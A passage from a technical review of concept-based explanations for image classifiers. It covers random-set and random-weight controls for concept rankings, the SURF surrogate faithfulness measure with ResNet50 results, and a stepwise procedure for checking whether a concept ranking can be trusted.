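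De la Brosse and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind. They trained networks to recognise landscape concepts, such as roads, and checked whether each concept raised the logit for its own presence. All seven concepts scored above 0.5, from 0.62 for temporary grassland to 1.00 for roads and several others. This is good evidence that the CAVs point in roughly the right direction. The test doesn't check a ranking, though, because they didn't report how other concepts scored in the same networks. If woodland also scored 1.00 in the hedgerow network, the two would be tied.

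A method that works on one network may fail on another, where the concepts may be fainter or overlap more, so the analyst can also run controls on the network being explained. The simplest control is to rank sets of random images alongside the concepts, with the same number of images in every set. If a random set comes third, there is little reason to trust the order from third place down. With 19 random sets, a meaningless concept has a 5 percent chance of ranking above them all.

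Another control is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis on the same images. If the ranking hardly changes, it probably reflects the images or the network's architecture more than anything the network learned. Scores from the random network may still be far from 0.5, because it also responds to colours and textures.

### Recomputing the output from the concepts

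Kumar and Ahuja propose replacing deletion tests with a surrogate, a simple formula that recomputes the network's output from the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to automatically discovered concepts in the last layer before the logits. For each class, it estimates

logit = Σₖ (importance of concept *k* × amount of concept *k*)

It then compares the results with the network's real outputs for all classes. One version averages the errors in the logits. Another converts the logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error.

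A check of the measure itself used a ResNet50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The check started with a perfect explanation built from the network's final weights, then randomised parts of that explanation. The results were averaged over ten random seeds.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same predicted class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 100% |
| Correct directions, random importances | 0.862 | 97.5% |
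| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Predicting the right class is not enough to show that a ranking can be trusted, since an explanation with random importances predicted it 97.5 percent of the time. One older measure gave that explanation a perfect score because it ignored the importances. Another did worse, with one version matching the network's class for only 9 percent of images when given the perfect explanation but 98 percent when given the completely random one.

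However, the perfect explanation has only one direction per class, so randomising the importances changes the balance between classes but cannot change the order of concepts within a class. The experiment shows that SURF can detect wrong importances, but not that it can detect a wrong ranking.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder had the smallest error in probabilities, 0.195. CRAFT, which combines non-negative matrix factorisation with Sobol indices, had an error of 0.878, almost as large as the completely random explanation's. When the network estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.7 years on average, and another method's by 32.6 years. With more concepts, four of the methods improved only slightly or got worse.

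These results are strong evidence that most of the explanations can't reproduce the network's output with a simple sum, but they don't show that the rankings are wrong. If two concepts are present in equal amounts and have weights of 4 and 2, their Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The indices rank the concepts correctly, but using them as weights gives a very inaccurate logit. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit images of other classes poorly. This poor fit matters less for a ranking that applies only to zebra photos.

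An analyst could test a ranking by swapping the weights of two concepts in the surrogate and checking whether its error increases. As in a joint regression, the test works only if the amounts of the two concepts differ in enough photos. Kumar and Ahuja didn't try this, and SURF doesn't yet work for earlier layers.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

The steps below start with the cheaper checks. The evidence supports them individually, not as a complete procedure.

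| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide which places matter and fix the number of runs. | Statistical theory |
| 2. Test each concept's classifier on held-out images and compare the CAVs with one another. | Nicolson and colleagues' experiments on overlapping concepts |
| 3. Rank sets of random images alongside the concepts. | Indirect: Pfau and colleagues reduced false alarms with shuffled labels but didn't test rankings |
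| 4. Repeat the whole analysis with new or bootstrapped concept and reference images. | Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments on both kinds of image |
| 5. Test the differences between concepts and report an interval for each place. | Proofs, simulations and tests on input features, but not on concepts |
| 6. Repeat the analysis with another layer and another probe dataset. | Experiments by Nicolson and colleagues on layers and by Ramaswamy and colleagues on datasets |
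| 7. Delete the leading concepts one at a time and check that the altered activations are realistic. | Disputed, especially in early layers |
| 8. Add or remove the leading concept in real images, or retrain the network on data where it no longer predicts the outcome. | Individual cases, such as Rane and colleagues' study of binge drinking |

If the top concepts' intervals from step 5 overlap, the analyst should report them as a group, such as "striped and zigzagged, order uncertain", and test every concept in the group in steps 7 and 8. If a concept ranks first in every run but removing it from real images doesn't affect the output, the analyst should usually trust the image test over the ranking, because it measures the model's response directly. The image test can mislead when another concept can take the removed one's place, so the analyst should also try removing the leading concepts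 together.
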